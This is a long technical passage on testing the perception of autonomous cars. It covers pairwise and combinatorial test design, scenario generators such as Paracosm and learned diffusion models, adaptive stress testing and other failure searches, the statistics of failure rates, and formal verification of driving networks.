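Each new point lands in a region that the earlier ones left empty. The method works less well with many factors and few tests. The ninth and tenth factors use bases 23 and 29, so in the first 22 tests their values rise together, and no test combines a high value of one with a low value of the other. Scrambling, which shuffles the digits in a fixed way, largely removes this pattern.

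### Covering pairs instead of every combination

The ten factors in the table have four values each, which gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. At one minute per test, running them all would take about two years. Combinatorial testing relies on the assumption that most failures need only a few factors to have particular values at the same time. In pairwise testing, its simplest useful form, every value of every factor occurs at least once with every value of every other factor.

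Ten factors form 45 pairs of factors, and each pair of factors has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values. That makes 720 value pairs. One test covers 45 of them at once, so at least 16 tests are necessary. The following construction covers all 720 with 28:

1. Number the values of each factor from 1 to 4. For five factors with four values each, there is a standard table of 16 tests, called an orthogonal array, in which every value pair appears exactly once.
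2. Use this table for factors 1 to 5, and use the same table again for factors 6 to 10. In each test, factor 6 then has the same value number as factor 1, factor 7 the same as factor 2, and so on.
3. Only pairs with different value numbers in these matching factors are still missing. There are 12 ways to choose two different numbers in order. For each, add a test that gives the first number to factors 1 to 5 and the second to factors 6 to 10.

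Software tools can produce such lists automatically, including for factors with different numbers of values. Random testing needs more tests to cover every pair. After 28 random tests, about 118 of the 720 pairs would still be missing on average, and it takes about 150 random tests to have a 95 per cent chance of covering all the pairs.

The saving would also be large in the finer version of Vassilev and colleagues' stop-sign study, where 25 tests can cover every pair of parameter values in the 12,500 combinations. The study could have used the time saved to test different roads, speeds and signs.

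If two values cannot occur together and the tester deletes the test that contains them, up to 44 valid pairs are lost with it. To avoid this, the tester has to enter the restriction into the tool before it builds the list of tests.

### What pairwise testing misses

Some failures occur only when three factors take particular values together. A network might detect a pedestrian despite any two of darkness, the pedestrian being half hidden, and a yaw error of 1 degree, but miss the pedestrian when all three coincide. The ten factors have 7,680 such triples. Each test covers 120 of them, so 28 tests can cover no more than 3,360, or 44 per cent. If every triple is equally likely to be the one that causes a failure, the 28 tests will probably miss it. Covering all the triples takes more than 64 carefully chosen tests, or about 760 random ones.

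Failures can also occur between the chosen values, as Mori and colleagues' results suggest. One remedy is to let each value represent a range, so that "40 km/h" means any speed from 35 to 45 km/h. The software then draws a new speed from that range for every test.

Random variation can also hide a failure, even when a test uses the right combination of conditions. If sensor noise makes the detector lose a pedestrian in one run out of ten, ten runs with different random seeds would raise the chance of seeing the failure from 10 to 65 per cent.

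One fault can also hide another. If 15 per cent mud on the lens causes a failure in almost every test that includes it, the tester learns little about the other factors from those tests. The tester should record that value, remove it and generate a new list to test the remaining values.

Pairs of values also don't describe the order of events. A lidar dropout just before a pedestrian steps out may be worse than one just after. If a sensor can be working or faulty in each second of a ten-second scenario, there are 1,024 possible patterns, which take 10,240 seconds to simulate. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems against Sensor and Actuator Error Combinations*, Minnerup and Knoll reduce this time by dividing the simulation into short pieces and running any piece that several patterns share only once. Even reusing only identical beginnings cuts the total in this example to 2,046 seconds.

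Finally, the share of pairwise tests that fail is not the failure rate on the road, because the test list gives a yaw error of 2 degrees as much weight as no error, although no error is far more common.

### Paracosm

*Paracosm* (Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues, 2019) describes a test language for driving simulations. A test program assembles road segments, vehicles, pedestrians and weather, and can let some of their properties vary over an interval, such as light intensity from 0.2 to 1, or a list, such as two, four or six lanes. Objects can also react to each other. For example, a pedestrian might start to cross when the car comes within a certain distance, so the encounter still happens if the car drives more slowly than expected.

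The program also contains monitors, which check conditions during the run. One records collisions, and another checks that the car has travelled a minimum distance, since a car that never moves would otherwise pass.

Paracosm samples discrete parameters at random and continuous ones from a Halton sequence. It measures how well the tests cover the continuous parameters by dispersion, the volume of the largest rectangular block of the parameter space that contains no test. A dispersion of 0.05 means any rectangular block of failures larger than 5 per cent of the space contains at least one test.

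Majumdar and colleagues carried out three case studies with networks they had trained in their own simulator. In the first, a network marked which pixels of a camera image showed the road. They had trained it on 191 images of a two-lane road with five cars at noon, and tested it on 100 images in which they varied the lanes, the cars and the light. The network found 73 per cent of the road's pixels on average at noon and 54 per cent in the evening. The evening light was dimmer and also came from the opposite direction, so the experiment cannot show which change caused the drop.

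The second study used a network that steers and accelerates directly from camera images. A pedestrian walked into the road at 2 to 10 m/s when the car was 30 to 60 m away. The researchers ran 100 tests with each sampling method:

| Result | Random sampling | Halton sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with a collision | 7 | 10 |
| Fastest collision | 10.5 m/s | 11.3 m/s |
| Dispersion | 0.092 | 0.041 |

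The largest gap left by the Halton sequence was less than half as large as the one left by random sampling. The difference in the number of collisions was small enough to be due to chance, so the evidence that the Halton sequence gives better coverage is stronger than the evidence that it finds more failures. Adding a search that concentrated on the fastest collisions doubled the number found with the Halton sequence to 20. The range of pedestrian speeds is also questionable. The training data contained only pedestrians walking at 1 m/s, and few people can run at 10 m/s, so some of the failures may involve pedestrians the car will never meet.

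In the third study the car followed another vehicle. The researchers varied the initial gap, the other vehicle's top speed and colour, the number of lanes and the fog. Of 100 tests, 14 ended in a collision, and in 16 the car barely moved.

| Fog density | Tests | Collisions | Car barely moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower half of the range | 51 | 12 | 1 |
| Upper half of the range | 49 | 0 | 15 |

The published breakdown by fog density leaves out two of the 14 collisions. Dense fog often stopped the car from driving at all, so a tester who counted only collisions would wrongly conclude that it makes the car safer. The car also appeared to perform best behind a blue vehicle, although the network had seen only a red one in training. This could easily be chance, because each colour had only 22 to 27 tests.

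The networks in these studies had little training and ran in a simple simulated world, so their failure rates don't apply to production cars. The more lasting result is that a test program of at most 70 lines was enough to define each study.

### Varying the scene and the camera in stages

Paracosm varies the world but pays little attention to the condition of the sensors. A different kind of synthetic-data system, built for testing camera networks, varies both in three stages:

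1. A scene generator lays out a street and places buildings, people, vehicles and trees at random, following written rules about what may stand where. It rejects objects that overlap.
2. A second program changes selected parameters of that scene, such as a person's position and orientation or the time of day, which also moves the shadows.
3. A sensor model adds noise, blur, coloured fringes from the lens and automatic exposure to the finished image.

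Running the stages in this order saves a lot of computing, because changing the sensor parameters only requires repeating the third stage. Rendering one image with physically correct light took the developers 10 to 15 minutes, but they could then test 21 levels of noise on that image. A tester with limited computing time can likewise combine each rendered scene with several sensor states, such as those from a pairwise list.

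Two of the three networks in that noise test performed slightly better as noise first increased, then worse as it increased further. This is probably because their training images contained some noise, so a perfectly clean image was slightly unfamiliar. Testers should therefore match the simulated sensor to the real one before adding faults, or the starting score will be too low.

Varying the scene revealed other weaknesses. In about 30,000 images of one person each, one network's results began to drop when 15 per cent of the person was hidden, and another's at 35 per cent. Results varied widely at every level of occlusion, so occlusion alone predicts failure poorly. In another experiment, the developers looked only at pedestrians who were large in the image and less than a quarter hidden. The detector still missed some of them, depending on their clothes. It never found a man in white hospital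 clothing, and often missed people in traditional Arab dress. A recording would rarely contain enough people dressed in these ways to reveal the problem, and randomly varying the weather would not reveal it unless clothing was varied too.

The developers' simulated city was flat and had only rectangular street layouts, and its people followed fixed movements regardless of what the car did. The method therefore suits open-loop tests of a camera network. A car with lidar and radar also needs models of those sensors, and all the sensor models must use the same scene. *From Model-Based to Data-Driven Simulation* (2023) describes how LiDARSim, a lidar simulator, traces laser rays through a reconstructed scene and then uses a neural network to add realistic deviations and noise. According to the paper, realistic radar noise is particularly difficult to simulate because radar data are sparser and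 more random.

### Generating roads to suit the sensors

Test roads should vary more in shape than a flat grid of streets, since a bend or a crest determines where other vehicles enter the sensors' view. *RoadGen* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) generates complete road networks by connecting eight types of component, each with adjustable parameters. It varies the roads independently of which sensors the car has.

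Ponn, Lanz and Diermeyer (2020), in *Automatic Generation of Road Geometries to Create Challenging Scenarios for Automated Vehicles*, start from the sensors instead. They ask how another vehicle would have to approach the car to be as hard as possible for the car's sensors to detect, then work out what road would produce that approach. The method has three steps.

The first step is to divide the space ahead of the car into a grid and use simple sensor models to calculate the probability P of detecting a vehicle at each point. P is higher where sensor coverage overlaps and zero where there is no coverage.

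Second, a route-finding algorithm called A* looks for the cheapest path from a starting point up to 300 m away to the car. A step of length d costs

d × (k + P) / (k + 1)

where k sets the balance between a short path and a hidden one. With k = 0.1, a metre in full view costs 1 and a metre out of view costs 0.09, so the algorithm will accept a detour of up to 11 m out of view to avoid one metre in full view. With k = 0.5 it accepts only 3 m. In their example, the path was 344 m long with k = 0.1 and 308 m long with k = 0.5, which is close to the straight-line distance of 301 m.

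Third, they turn this path into a road. The path describes movement relative to the car, but both vehicles are moving, the car at 130 km/h and the other at 80 km/h. The software calculates the positions both vehicles need to produce this relative movement, in steps of a hundredth of a second, and draws a road around their tracks. In the worked example, the encounter lasts 14 seconds and the car covers 508 m.

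The method needs only a model of the sensors, so an outside testing body can use it without access to the manufacturer's driving software. But about 400 m into the example, the other vehicle leaves the road, so no motorway allowed by the German design rules could produce exactly that approach. In good weather, the overlapping sensors still detected the vehicle with a probability close to 100 per cent along much of the path. The scenario should be harder in rain or fog, but the researchers did not run it in a simulator or show that any network fails in it. The method also ignores other vehicles that block the view and weaknesses in the network itself.

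### Learned generators

All the methods so far require someone to write the rules and build the 3D models. Learned generators are instead trained on recordings of traffic. Some produce only the positions and movements of road users, which a conventional simulator then renders. Others produce the camera images or lidar points directly.

*PriorAug* (Yang and Qu, 2026) addresses the first kind with a generator that creates the opening state of a scenario, giving each vehicle a position, heading, speed and size. The generator fits the traffic to two inputs, which are the road's structure, such as lanes, boundaries and driving directions, and the interactions between vehicles, such as which one is following, merging or giving way.

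Simulations based on recent drives often take information about road structure and interactions from a car's own perception and mapping software, which makes mistakes. If a generator relies completely on its map, errors in the map may cause it to put vehicles in unrealistic places or on top of each other. Yang and Qu therefore deliberately degrade the inputs during training. A reliability value between 0 and 1 sets the probability of keeping each piece of the road structure, so with a value of 0.8 and 50 pieces, about 40 remain. A second reliability value weakens the information about interactions. The generator has to learn to produce plausible traffic from what remains.

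They report that, on recordings from Waymo's cars, this made the generator more robust to poor inputs and changes in traffic density, and made its scenes more physically plausible. But randomly deleting pieces of road is a simple model of map errors, since a real map may have a lane in the wrong place or lack a whole junction.

Many recent generators use diffusion. During training, the software adds random noise to a recorded image or traffic layout in many small steps, and a network learns to estimate the noise. To generate a new scene, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. At each step the network also receives the conditions, such as a map, a set of boxes for the road users, or a text like "wet street at dusk". A common technique strengthens their influence by making two estimates at each step, c with the conditions and u without them, and using

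u + w × (c − u)

With w = 1, the result is the conditional estimate. A larger w makes scenes follow the conditions more closely but also makes them more alike. A tester who wants variety should therefore not set w too high, and should vary both the conditions and the random starting noise.

A driving world model predicts what the sensors will measure next, given what they measured before and what the car does. This makes closed-loop tests possible without a hand-built 3D world. But each generated image becomes part of the input for the next, so small errors can accumulate. A parked car may slowly change shape, or a pedestrian who passes behind a van may never reappear. The generator causes the pedestrian's disappearance, but it looks like the kind of event a tester wants to study.

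Learned generators are good at supplying details that would take a long time to model by hand, such as thousands of building fronts, coats and plausible traffic arrangements. They can also combine a street from one recording with weather from another. They are less dependable for anything rare in their training data, which includes many of the conditions a tester needs most. A sensible approach is to choose the road, weather and traffic from the parameter space, use the generator to fill in their appearance, and then add mud, failed beams and yaw errors with explicit models. The tester then knows which sensor error each test contains.

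### Wrong labels and impossible scenes

A conventional simulator produces the image and the ground-truth boxes from the same 3D objects, so the two match. A learned image generator takes the boxes as input but may not follow them. Where a box specifies a pedestrian, it may draw nothing, draw a lamp post, or place the pedestrian a metre to one side. It may also add a pedestrian that has no box, and a detector that correctly finds this pedestrian will be marked as raising a false alarm.

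Even a low rate of such errors distorts the results. Suppose the generator fails to draw 2 per cent of the requested pedestrians, and the detector finds 97 per cent of those it does draw. The measured recall is then 0.98 × 0.97, or 95.1 per cent, and about 40 per cent of the apparent misses are pedestrians the generator never drew.

Having people check the images is safer than filtering them automatically with a second detector. A filter that keeps only images in which the detector finds every requested object removes bad images, but it also removes correct ones that are hard to interpret, which are the most likely to reveal a weakness. People can instead check a random sample to estimate how often the labels are wrong, and then check every apparent failure before anyone tries to repair the network.

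Some impossible scenes are easier to detect by calculation. The software can reject scenes in which vehicles' bounding boxes overlap, and compare each vehicle's speed in successive frames. A car that goes from 10 to 13 m/s in a tenth of a second has accelerated at 30 m/s², about three times what ordinary tyres allow. With several sensors, the software can also check that each object appears at the same place in the camera image and the lidar points, after allowing for any misalignment the tester added on purpose.

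These checks should reject only physically impossible scenarios. Cars sometimes drive on the wrong side of the road, even though this breaks traffic rules. A filter that removed everything unusual would leave only the ordinary traffic already in the recordings.

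## Searching for the scenarios in which perception fails

In a sampling plan, whether random or fixed in advance, the choice of each test does not depend on earlier results. That works when failures are common. If a network fails in one test out of 20, a hundred tests will probably reveal several failures. If it fails in one out of 100,000, finding the first failure takes 100,000 random tests on average, or about 69 days at one minute per test.

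Tests that the system passes can also help locate failures. Suppose the tracker must confirm a pedestrian at 27 m or farther, and does so at 40 m in clear air, 33 m in light fog and 29 m in thicker fog. It passes all three tests, but the distance shrinks as the fog thickens, so denser fog is where to look for a failure. A search uses such results to choose the next test. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reviews 110 studies of corner cases, the rare situations a driving system cannot handle. The studies that try to identify such cases usually combine a search algorithm with a simulator.

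### The search loop

1. The search algorithm, or optimiser, sets the scenario's parameters, such as the car's speed, the fog and the yaw error of a camera.
2. The simulator runs the scenario and produces sensor data. In an open-loop test, software corrupts a recording instead.
3. The perception network processes the data. The tracker and planner also run if the definition of failure depends on them.
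4. A scoring function turns the result into a number that shows how close the run came to failing.
5. The optimiser uses this score and the earlier ones to choose the next parameters, and the loop repeats until the computing time runs out.

The score has to be graded, because a pass/fail score can't guide the optimiser until it finds its first failure by luck. For the pass mark above, a suitable score is the distance at which the tracker confirms the pedestrian, minus 27 m. The optimiser searches for the lowest score, and any score below zero is a failure. In a closed-loop test, the score can be the smallest gap between the car and the pedestrian.

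A search also exploits any flaw in the score or the parameter ranges. If the score counts single missed frames, the search will collect scenes in which glare hides a vehicle for one frame, although *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* notes that tracking will very likely repair such a miss. If the ranges allow pedestrians to run at 10 m/s, most of the tests may involve such pedestrians. If the sensor noise is random, the lowest score may be partly due to chance, so the tester should repeat the worst tests with new random seeds.

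### Adaptive stress testing

A few parameters can describe steady fog, but an error that changes from moment to moment needs many more. For example, two noise values at each of 50 time steps make 100 numbers to choose. Adaptive stress testing (AST) chooses them one step at a time. Researchers first applied AST to an aircraft collision avoidance system, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to cars.

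AST uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward. Here the program is an adversary, and its actions are disturbances, such as an error in a pedestrian's measured position. After each action the simulator advances by one step and returns a reward:

- log p(a) for each step before the end, where p(a) is the probability of disturbance a according to a model of the sensor's errors
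- 0 when the run reaches a failure
- −α, a large penalty, if the run ends without one.

The probability of a sequence of independent disturbances is the product of their probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The adversary therefore gets the highest total reward by finding the most likely sequence that leads to a failure.

For Gaussian noise, an error of z standard deviations lowers the reward by z²/2 compared with no error. Suppose the tracker loses a pedestrian after either a single error of 3 standard deviations or eleven successive errors of 1.5. The single error lowers the reward by 4.5 and the eleven smaller ones lower it by 12.4 in total, so AST favours the single error, which is about 2,600 times as likely under this model. The penalty α has to be larger than these reductions. If it were only 3, the adversary would get the highest reward by adding no noise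 and accepting the penalty.

Koren and colleagues tested a simple driving model that approached a crosswalk at up to 40 km/h. The adversary controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the noise in their measured position and speed. The researchers compared Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the sequences tried so far and extends the promising branches, with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to propose the next disturbance. Both methods found collisions in all three versions of the scenario, but the neural network found more likely ones. It needed 0.8 to 1 million simulator steps, while the tree search needed 1.9 million to 1.6 billion. The tree search figures are the average for one run multiplied by 100 to allow for repeats.

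In two of the three versions, the pedestrian was to blame for the collision, so the engineers had no reason to change the car. The third exposed a design fault, because the car ignored pedestrians until they had stepped into the road. Koren and colleagues conclude that the definition of failure should include only collisions for which the car is responsible. The most likely collisions needed almost no sensor noise, since moving the pedestrian was enough. A tester who wants to study perception should therefore set the pedestrians' movements in advance and let the adversary control only the sensor errors.

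The reward also treats the noise in each image as independent, which makes lasting errors seem too unlikely. A constant offset of 2 standard deviations over 12 images incurs a penalty of 12 × 2 = 24, which makes it e⁻²⁴, or about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, times as likely as no error. But a single knock to the sensor can cause that offset, so AST would overlook one of the most ordinary sensor errors. If the adversary instead chooses a lasting offset at the start of the run, the penalty is 2 and the factor is 0.14.

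### Rain on a lidar network

*How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) applied AST to the perception system itself, which consisted of a lidar detector (PointPillars), a tracker (AB3DMOT) and a network that predicts where each vehicle will go (CoverNet). It counted a large error in the system's output as a failure, whether or not the error would cause a crash, so the tests could use recordings instead of a closed-loop simulator.

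They began with one vehicle turning left. In each frame, every lidar point on it had an independent 10 per cent chance of disappearing. If the adversary removes n of m points, the probability of that choice is

p(a) = 0.1ⁿ × 0.9ᵐ⁻ⁿ

Each additional missing point makes the disturbance nine times less likely, so AST searches for a failure that needs few missing points. It found a failure in which removing 15 points from the front of the vehicle in a single frame turned the detected heading by almost 180 degrees, so the system predicted that the vehicle would drive in the opposite direction. For comparison, the researchers adapted an attack that removes the points a detector relies on most. That attack removed 112 points over the whole sequence and hid the vehicle completely. A tester who used only that attack would have missed the more likely failure, in which the detector finds the vehicle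 but reverses its heading.

The main experiment used the 123 nuScenes validation scenes recorded in clear weather, each 20 seconds long. A physics-based rain simulation removed lidar points, added range noise and created false echoes from drops. A tracking failure meant a position error above 2 m or a lost track. A prediction failure meant that all five of the most confident predictions ended more than 15 m from the vehicle's true position. The researchers ignored failures that also occurred without rain. They allowed the tree search and random search up to 2,000 iterations each per scene.

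| Rain and type of failure | Scenes with a failure, random search | Scenes with a failure, AST |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 40 mm/h, tracking or prediction | 25.1% | 51.2% |
| 5 to 15 mm/h, tracking or prediction | 22.1% | 31.7% |
| 5 to 15 mm/h, prediction only | 21.9% | 29.3% |

AST found failures in twice as many scenes in heavy rain, but in only about 1.4 times as many in lighter rain. The result in lighter rain matters more for a car whose ODD stops at moderate rain. AST also took 90 minutes per scene, compared with 60, so part of its lead comes from extra computing time. The attack found failures in 69.1 per cent of scenes, but it took 200 minutes per scene and removed points in patterns that rain is unlikely to produce.

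Every failure in the first two rows was a tracking failure, because the rain made the tracker lose vehicles before the prediction network could fail. The researchers found prediction failures only after they stopped counting tracking failures. In one scene, rain made a car that was accelerating straight ahead appear to turn into the test car's lane. Delecki and colleagues suggest that this could cause unnecessary hard braking, but they cannot tell from their recordings whether it would.

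### Three other ways to choose the next test

AST suits errors that change over time. For other tests, one of these methods may be simpler:

| Method | How it chooses the next test | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | Predicts the score of untried tests | A few parameters, slow simulations |
| Evolutionary search | Combines and alters the worst-scoring tests | Many parameters, several scores |
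| Fuzzing | Makes small random changes to an existing test | Scenes with changing numbers of objects |

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far. For every untried test, the model gives an expected score and a standard deviation, which is small near earlier tests and large far from them. If low scores are bad, a common rule is to run the test with the lowest value of

expected score − k × standard deviation

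Suppose one test has an expected margin of 3 m with a standard deviation of 1 m, and another has 9 m with a standard deviation of 5 m. The rule picks the first with k = 0, but with k = 2 it subtracts two standard deviations from each margin, which gives 1 m and −1 m, so it picks the second, whose expected margin is larger but much less certain. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) applies the method to simulated testing of driving functions. The method is harder to apply to perception because its model usually assumes that similar tests have similar scores, so it would predict a pass at isolated outliers like those that Mori and colleagues found.

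Evolutionary search runs a group of tests, keeps the most dangerous ones, and produces the next group by exchanging parameters between them and making random changes. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) used it on the Apollo driving software in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, with 16 types of camera fault and 8 types of lidar fault. For each fault, they generated 100 traffic scenarios and searched for the most harmful fault settings, such as the length, angle and transparency of raindrops on the lens. They combined a camera fault with a lidar fault only when the same condition could cause both, as when strong light overexposes the camera and disturbs the lidar.

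The search used two scores, which measured how much closer the fault brought the car to a collision and how far it moved the car from the path it took without the fault. The researchers counted a safety violation only if the car drove safely through the same scenario with working sensors. This separated violations caused by sensor faults from those caused by the planner. Piazzoni and colleagues used their perfect-perception runs for the same purpose.

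Tian and colleagues then reproduced more than 60 per cent of the violations with a real car. This is some of the strongest evidence that a simulated search can find real problems. However, their violations include speeding, running a red light, blocking other road users and failing to reach the destination, so a car that recognised a broken camera and stopped safely at the roadside would also count as a failure. Testers who use this method should list collisions separately.

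Pham, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested a later version of Apollo. Their software started from scenes with one obstacle and applied one of six changes at a time: add, remove, swap, move or turn an obstacle, or change its speed. It kept each new scene that improved one of two scores. The first was the average number of obstacles Apollo failed to detect. The second was the number of newly activated neurons in the detection networks, which many testers use as a sign that a test exercises new behaviour.

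The researchers ran 1,200 rounds of five seconds each. In the 300 rounds that combined camera and lidar and used the neuron score, the median recall was 0.6, so in half of them Apollo missed at least 40 per cent of obstacles. It typically detected a car in 80 per cent of frames but a pedestrian in only 30 per cent. The researchers let selected rounds continue for up to 45 seconds and found 11 with serious consequences, including eight collisions. In one collision, Apollo detected the pedestrian in 45 per cent of frames over four seconds, and its detection became reliable only half a second before the impact. In another, it never detected a deer crossing the road.

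Searching with the neuron score produced scenes with most obstacles to the left of the car, while searching with the missed-obstacle score spread them around it. Activating more neurons did not lead to more missed obstacles, and measuring neuron activation required running the simulation at a fifth of normal speed. Scoring misses directly is therefore the better way to search for missed objects.

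Near misses also make good starting points for fuzzing. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri and Stocco (2025) predicted where the car was heading during a simulation, identified moments when it came close to failing, and tried small variations of them. Their method found 2.3 times as many failures as a random approach and was about 2.5 times faster. They tested complete driving systems, so these figures do not measure how much the method would help with perception alone.

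### When a search keeps finding the same failure

Because a search favors scenarios similar to those that have already caused failures, it can keep producing the same kind of failure, a problem engineers call mode collapse. For example, after generating a scene in which the network misses a pedestrian because the sun is low, the search can produce hundreds of similar scenes and never test a misaligned lidar.

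In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planner from a commercial self-driving truck. They simulated another vehicle cutting in ahead of the truck and added errors to that vehicle's perceived position. They compared random sampling with adaptive stress testing (AST) and diffusion sampling. Diffusion sampling starts with random noise sequences, keeps the 30 per cent that bring the vehicles closest together, trains a generator on them and repeats the process.

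| | Random sampling | AST | Diffusion sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Runs with a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Average log-probability of the noise in collisions | None | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Computing cost per collision | None | $0.023 | $0.518 |

AST caused far more collisions than diffusion sampling, but they all followed a similar pattern and needed much less likely noise. Needing such unlikely noise is a poor result for a method designed to find likely failures. In 1,000 training runs, which the table leaves out, AST learned to cause collisions but not with likely errors. Of diffusion sampling's nine collisions, four would have required harder braking than the truck could manage, and the researchers attribute the other five to the planner. They injected Gaussian position errors whose size came from a safety requirement, not from a real sensor, so a tester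 still has to check whether a perception network makes such errors.

One remedy is a novelty reward, which gives each test a bonus based on how much it differs from the failures already found. If the bonus is too small, the search keeps finding similar failures, and if it is too large, the search collects unusual scenes that the network handles well.

An archive lets a search collect failures that are both severe and varied without having to balance the two. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) describes one for robot controllers that act on images and instructions. The software divides the range of possible behaviours into a grid of cells and compares each new test only with failures in the same cell. For driving, the tester could define the cells by light, occlusion and sensor fault. With four values for each, there would be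 64 cells, and a moderate failure in low sun would stay in the archive even if the search found a hundred worse ones at night. The robot software also raises the threshold for new failures in each cell gradually, so one extreme failure does not immediately stop the search there.

An even simpler method is to split the search into smaller ones. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) reports that a single generator trained on four traffic scenarios missed some types of failure, so the researchers trained a separate one for each scenario.

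After the search, engineers can cluster similar failures to avoid investigating the same one repeatedly. Warner and colleagues reduced 300 AST failures to three groups, which differed mainly in the position error along the road. They then reconstructed a typical error sequence for each group, and these sequences caused collisions again, including in slightly different scenarios. The groups also help with repairs by showing when an error does the most damage.

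Clustering can also show that a search has added little variety to the failures found. *Dynasto* (2026) compared a genetic search with random search for the starting conditions of driving tests. The genetic search found slightly more groups of failures on average, but the difference could have been due to chance. Testers should therefore also run random search with the same number of tests and compare the number of groups as well as the number of failures.

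### Why a count of failures is not a failure rate

The same truck planner crashed in 94.6 per cent of runs with AST and in none of 2,000 random runs. AST's figure and the 3.1 per cent from diffusion sampling both come from methods designed to select harmful errors, so they don't estimate how often the truck would crash on the road.

Delecki and colleagues use "failure rate" for the share of scenes in which their search found at least one failure. This depends on how long the search runs. If each random rain sequence had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a failure, then 2,000 attempts would find at least one in

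1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ = 86 per cent

of scenes. With 100 attempts, the figure would be 10 per cent, although the network is the same. To estimate a rate, the tester has to reweight each result by how likely the test is on the road.

Finding fewer failures in a new version of the network doesn't prove that the new version is safer. The search may have adapted to the old version's weaknesses and need more time to find the new one's. If the search finds no failures, the network may be safe, or the search may have missed the scenarios in which the network fails.

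### Proving that a failure cannot happen

In formal verification, the tester defines a set of inputs, such as every version of a lidar scan in which each reading is off by no more than 5 cm, and a set of unsafe outputs. The verifier then tries either to prove by calculation that no input in the set produces an unsafe output, or to find one that does.

A simple method is to calculate the range that each value in the network can take. Suppose a detector's confidence is 2x − y, where x lies between 0.55 and 0.65 and y between 0.25 and 0.35. The lowest possible confidence is 2 × 0.55 − 0.35 = 0.75. If the detection threshold is 0.5, the tester can conclude without running any tests that no error within those limits will make the detector miss the object.

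In a large network, such ranges soon become too wide to be useful because the method ignores how values depend on each other. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, for example, the method gives x − x a range of −0.2 to 0.2, although the answer is always 0. More exact verifiers divide the problem into cases. A common type of neuron outputs zero when its input is negative and passes the input on when it is positive. If the noise could make the inputs of 30 such neurons either negative or positive, there are up to 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations. A good verifier can rule out many of them together, but the number of combinations still limits the size of network it can handle.

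Bellotti, Berta and colleagues used Marabou, an open-source verifier of this kind, in *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*. Their network parks a simulated car using 61 lidar rays in a single horizontal plane and a few signals from the car. It receives the last five readings at once, including 305 lidar values, and directly controls the throttle, brake, steering and direction of travel.

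The verification tool Marabou checked the network in three situations from successful parking manoeuvres, with two dangerous output ranges defined for each. With a car on either side of the parking space, for example, the network must not combine nearly full throttle with a hard left turn. Marabou ruled out all six ranges. However, the checks used the recorded lidar values without noise, so each covered only one input, and running the network once in each situation would have given the same answers.

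To study noise, the researchers added random errors to the lidar values and repeated the checks 1,000 times at each noise level. In one of the six checks, Gaussian noise led to the dangerous action in up to 11 per cent of cases. At higher noise levels the car often stayed still, which is safer, although nobody had trained it to. These random tests prove nothing about noise values that the software did not draw. Bellotti and colleagues leave verifying whole input ranges to future work, so the study does not establish any noise level at which the car is safe.

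Even a successful proof would cover only errors within the chosen limit, and Gaussian noise has no maximum. A limit of three standard deviations includes 99.73 per cent of errors in a single reading, but all 305 readings stay within it in only 44 per cent of inputs (0.9973³⁰⁵). A limit of five standard deviations would cover more than 99.9 per cent of inputs, but the proof would be much harder to obtain.

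A camera detector is a far larger problem, because a colour image of 1,600 by 900 pixels has 4.3 million values and no formula defines which possible images contain a pedestrian. Testers can still ask narrower questions, such as whether a detector keeps finding the pedestrian in one recorded image at every brightness between 80 and 120 per cent of the original. Brightness is the only unknown in that question, however many pixels the image has.

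## Checking that the scenarios are varied and representative

Testers want a set of scenarios to reveal weaknesses and to show how often the network will fail on the road. These aims conflict because revealing weaknesses takes a varied set with plenty of rare conditions, while estimating a failure rate takes a representative set, in which scenarios occur in roughly the same proportions as in real driving. If fog makes up 1 per cent of driving, a representative set of 2,000 tests includes only about 20 in fog, too few to learn much about how the network handles it. A varied set might include 1,000 in fog, but the share of failed tests would then be far higher than the failure rate on the road.

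### Coverage of the parameter space

Coverage is the share of a defined space of conditions that a test set reaches. The tester divides each parameter's range into a few values or intervals and calculates

coverage = combinations tested at least once / combinations that can occur

The result depends heavily on what counts as a combination. The earlier list of 28 pairwise tests, for ten factors with four values each, has four different coverages:

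| What the tester counts | Number in the space | Share the 28 tests reach |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | 40 | 100% |
| Pairs of values | 720 | 100% |
| Triples of values | 7,680 | At most 44% |
| Complete combinations | 1,048,576 | 0.003% |

A claim of "100 per cent coverage" means little unless the tester also states the set of conditions against which coverage was measured. The tester should count the conditions that occurred during the run, which may differ from those in the test plan. If the plan includes a half-hidden pedestrian but the car stops before the pedestrian comes into view, that run doesn't cover occlusion.

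With recordings of real traffic, nobody has a complete list of the types of scenario that exist. A standard statistical estimate, known as Good-Turing, gives the share of future scenarios that will belong to a type not yet recorded:

unseen share ≈ types recorded exactly once / scenarios recorded

If 1,000 recorded scenarios include 40 types that occur only once, about 4 per cent of future scenarios will be of a new type. This estimate assumes that the recordings are a random sample of driving, and it does not measure how dangerous the missing types are.

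### Distance between tests

Coverage treats two tests in the same cell as equal, even if they lie at opposite ends of it. Distance-based diversity avoids this by measuring how far apart the tests are. The tester divides each parameter by its range, so that every parameter runs from 0 to 1, and calculates the distance between tests x and y as

d(x, y) = √(sum over all parameters of (xᵢ − yᵢ)²)

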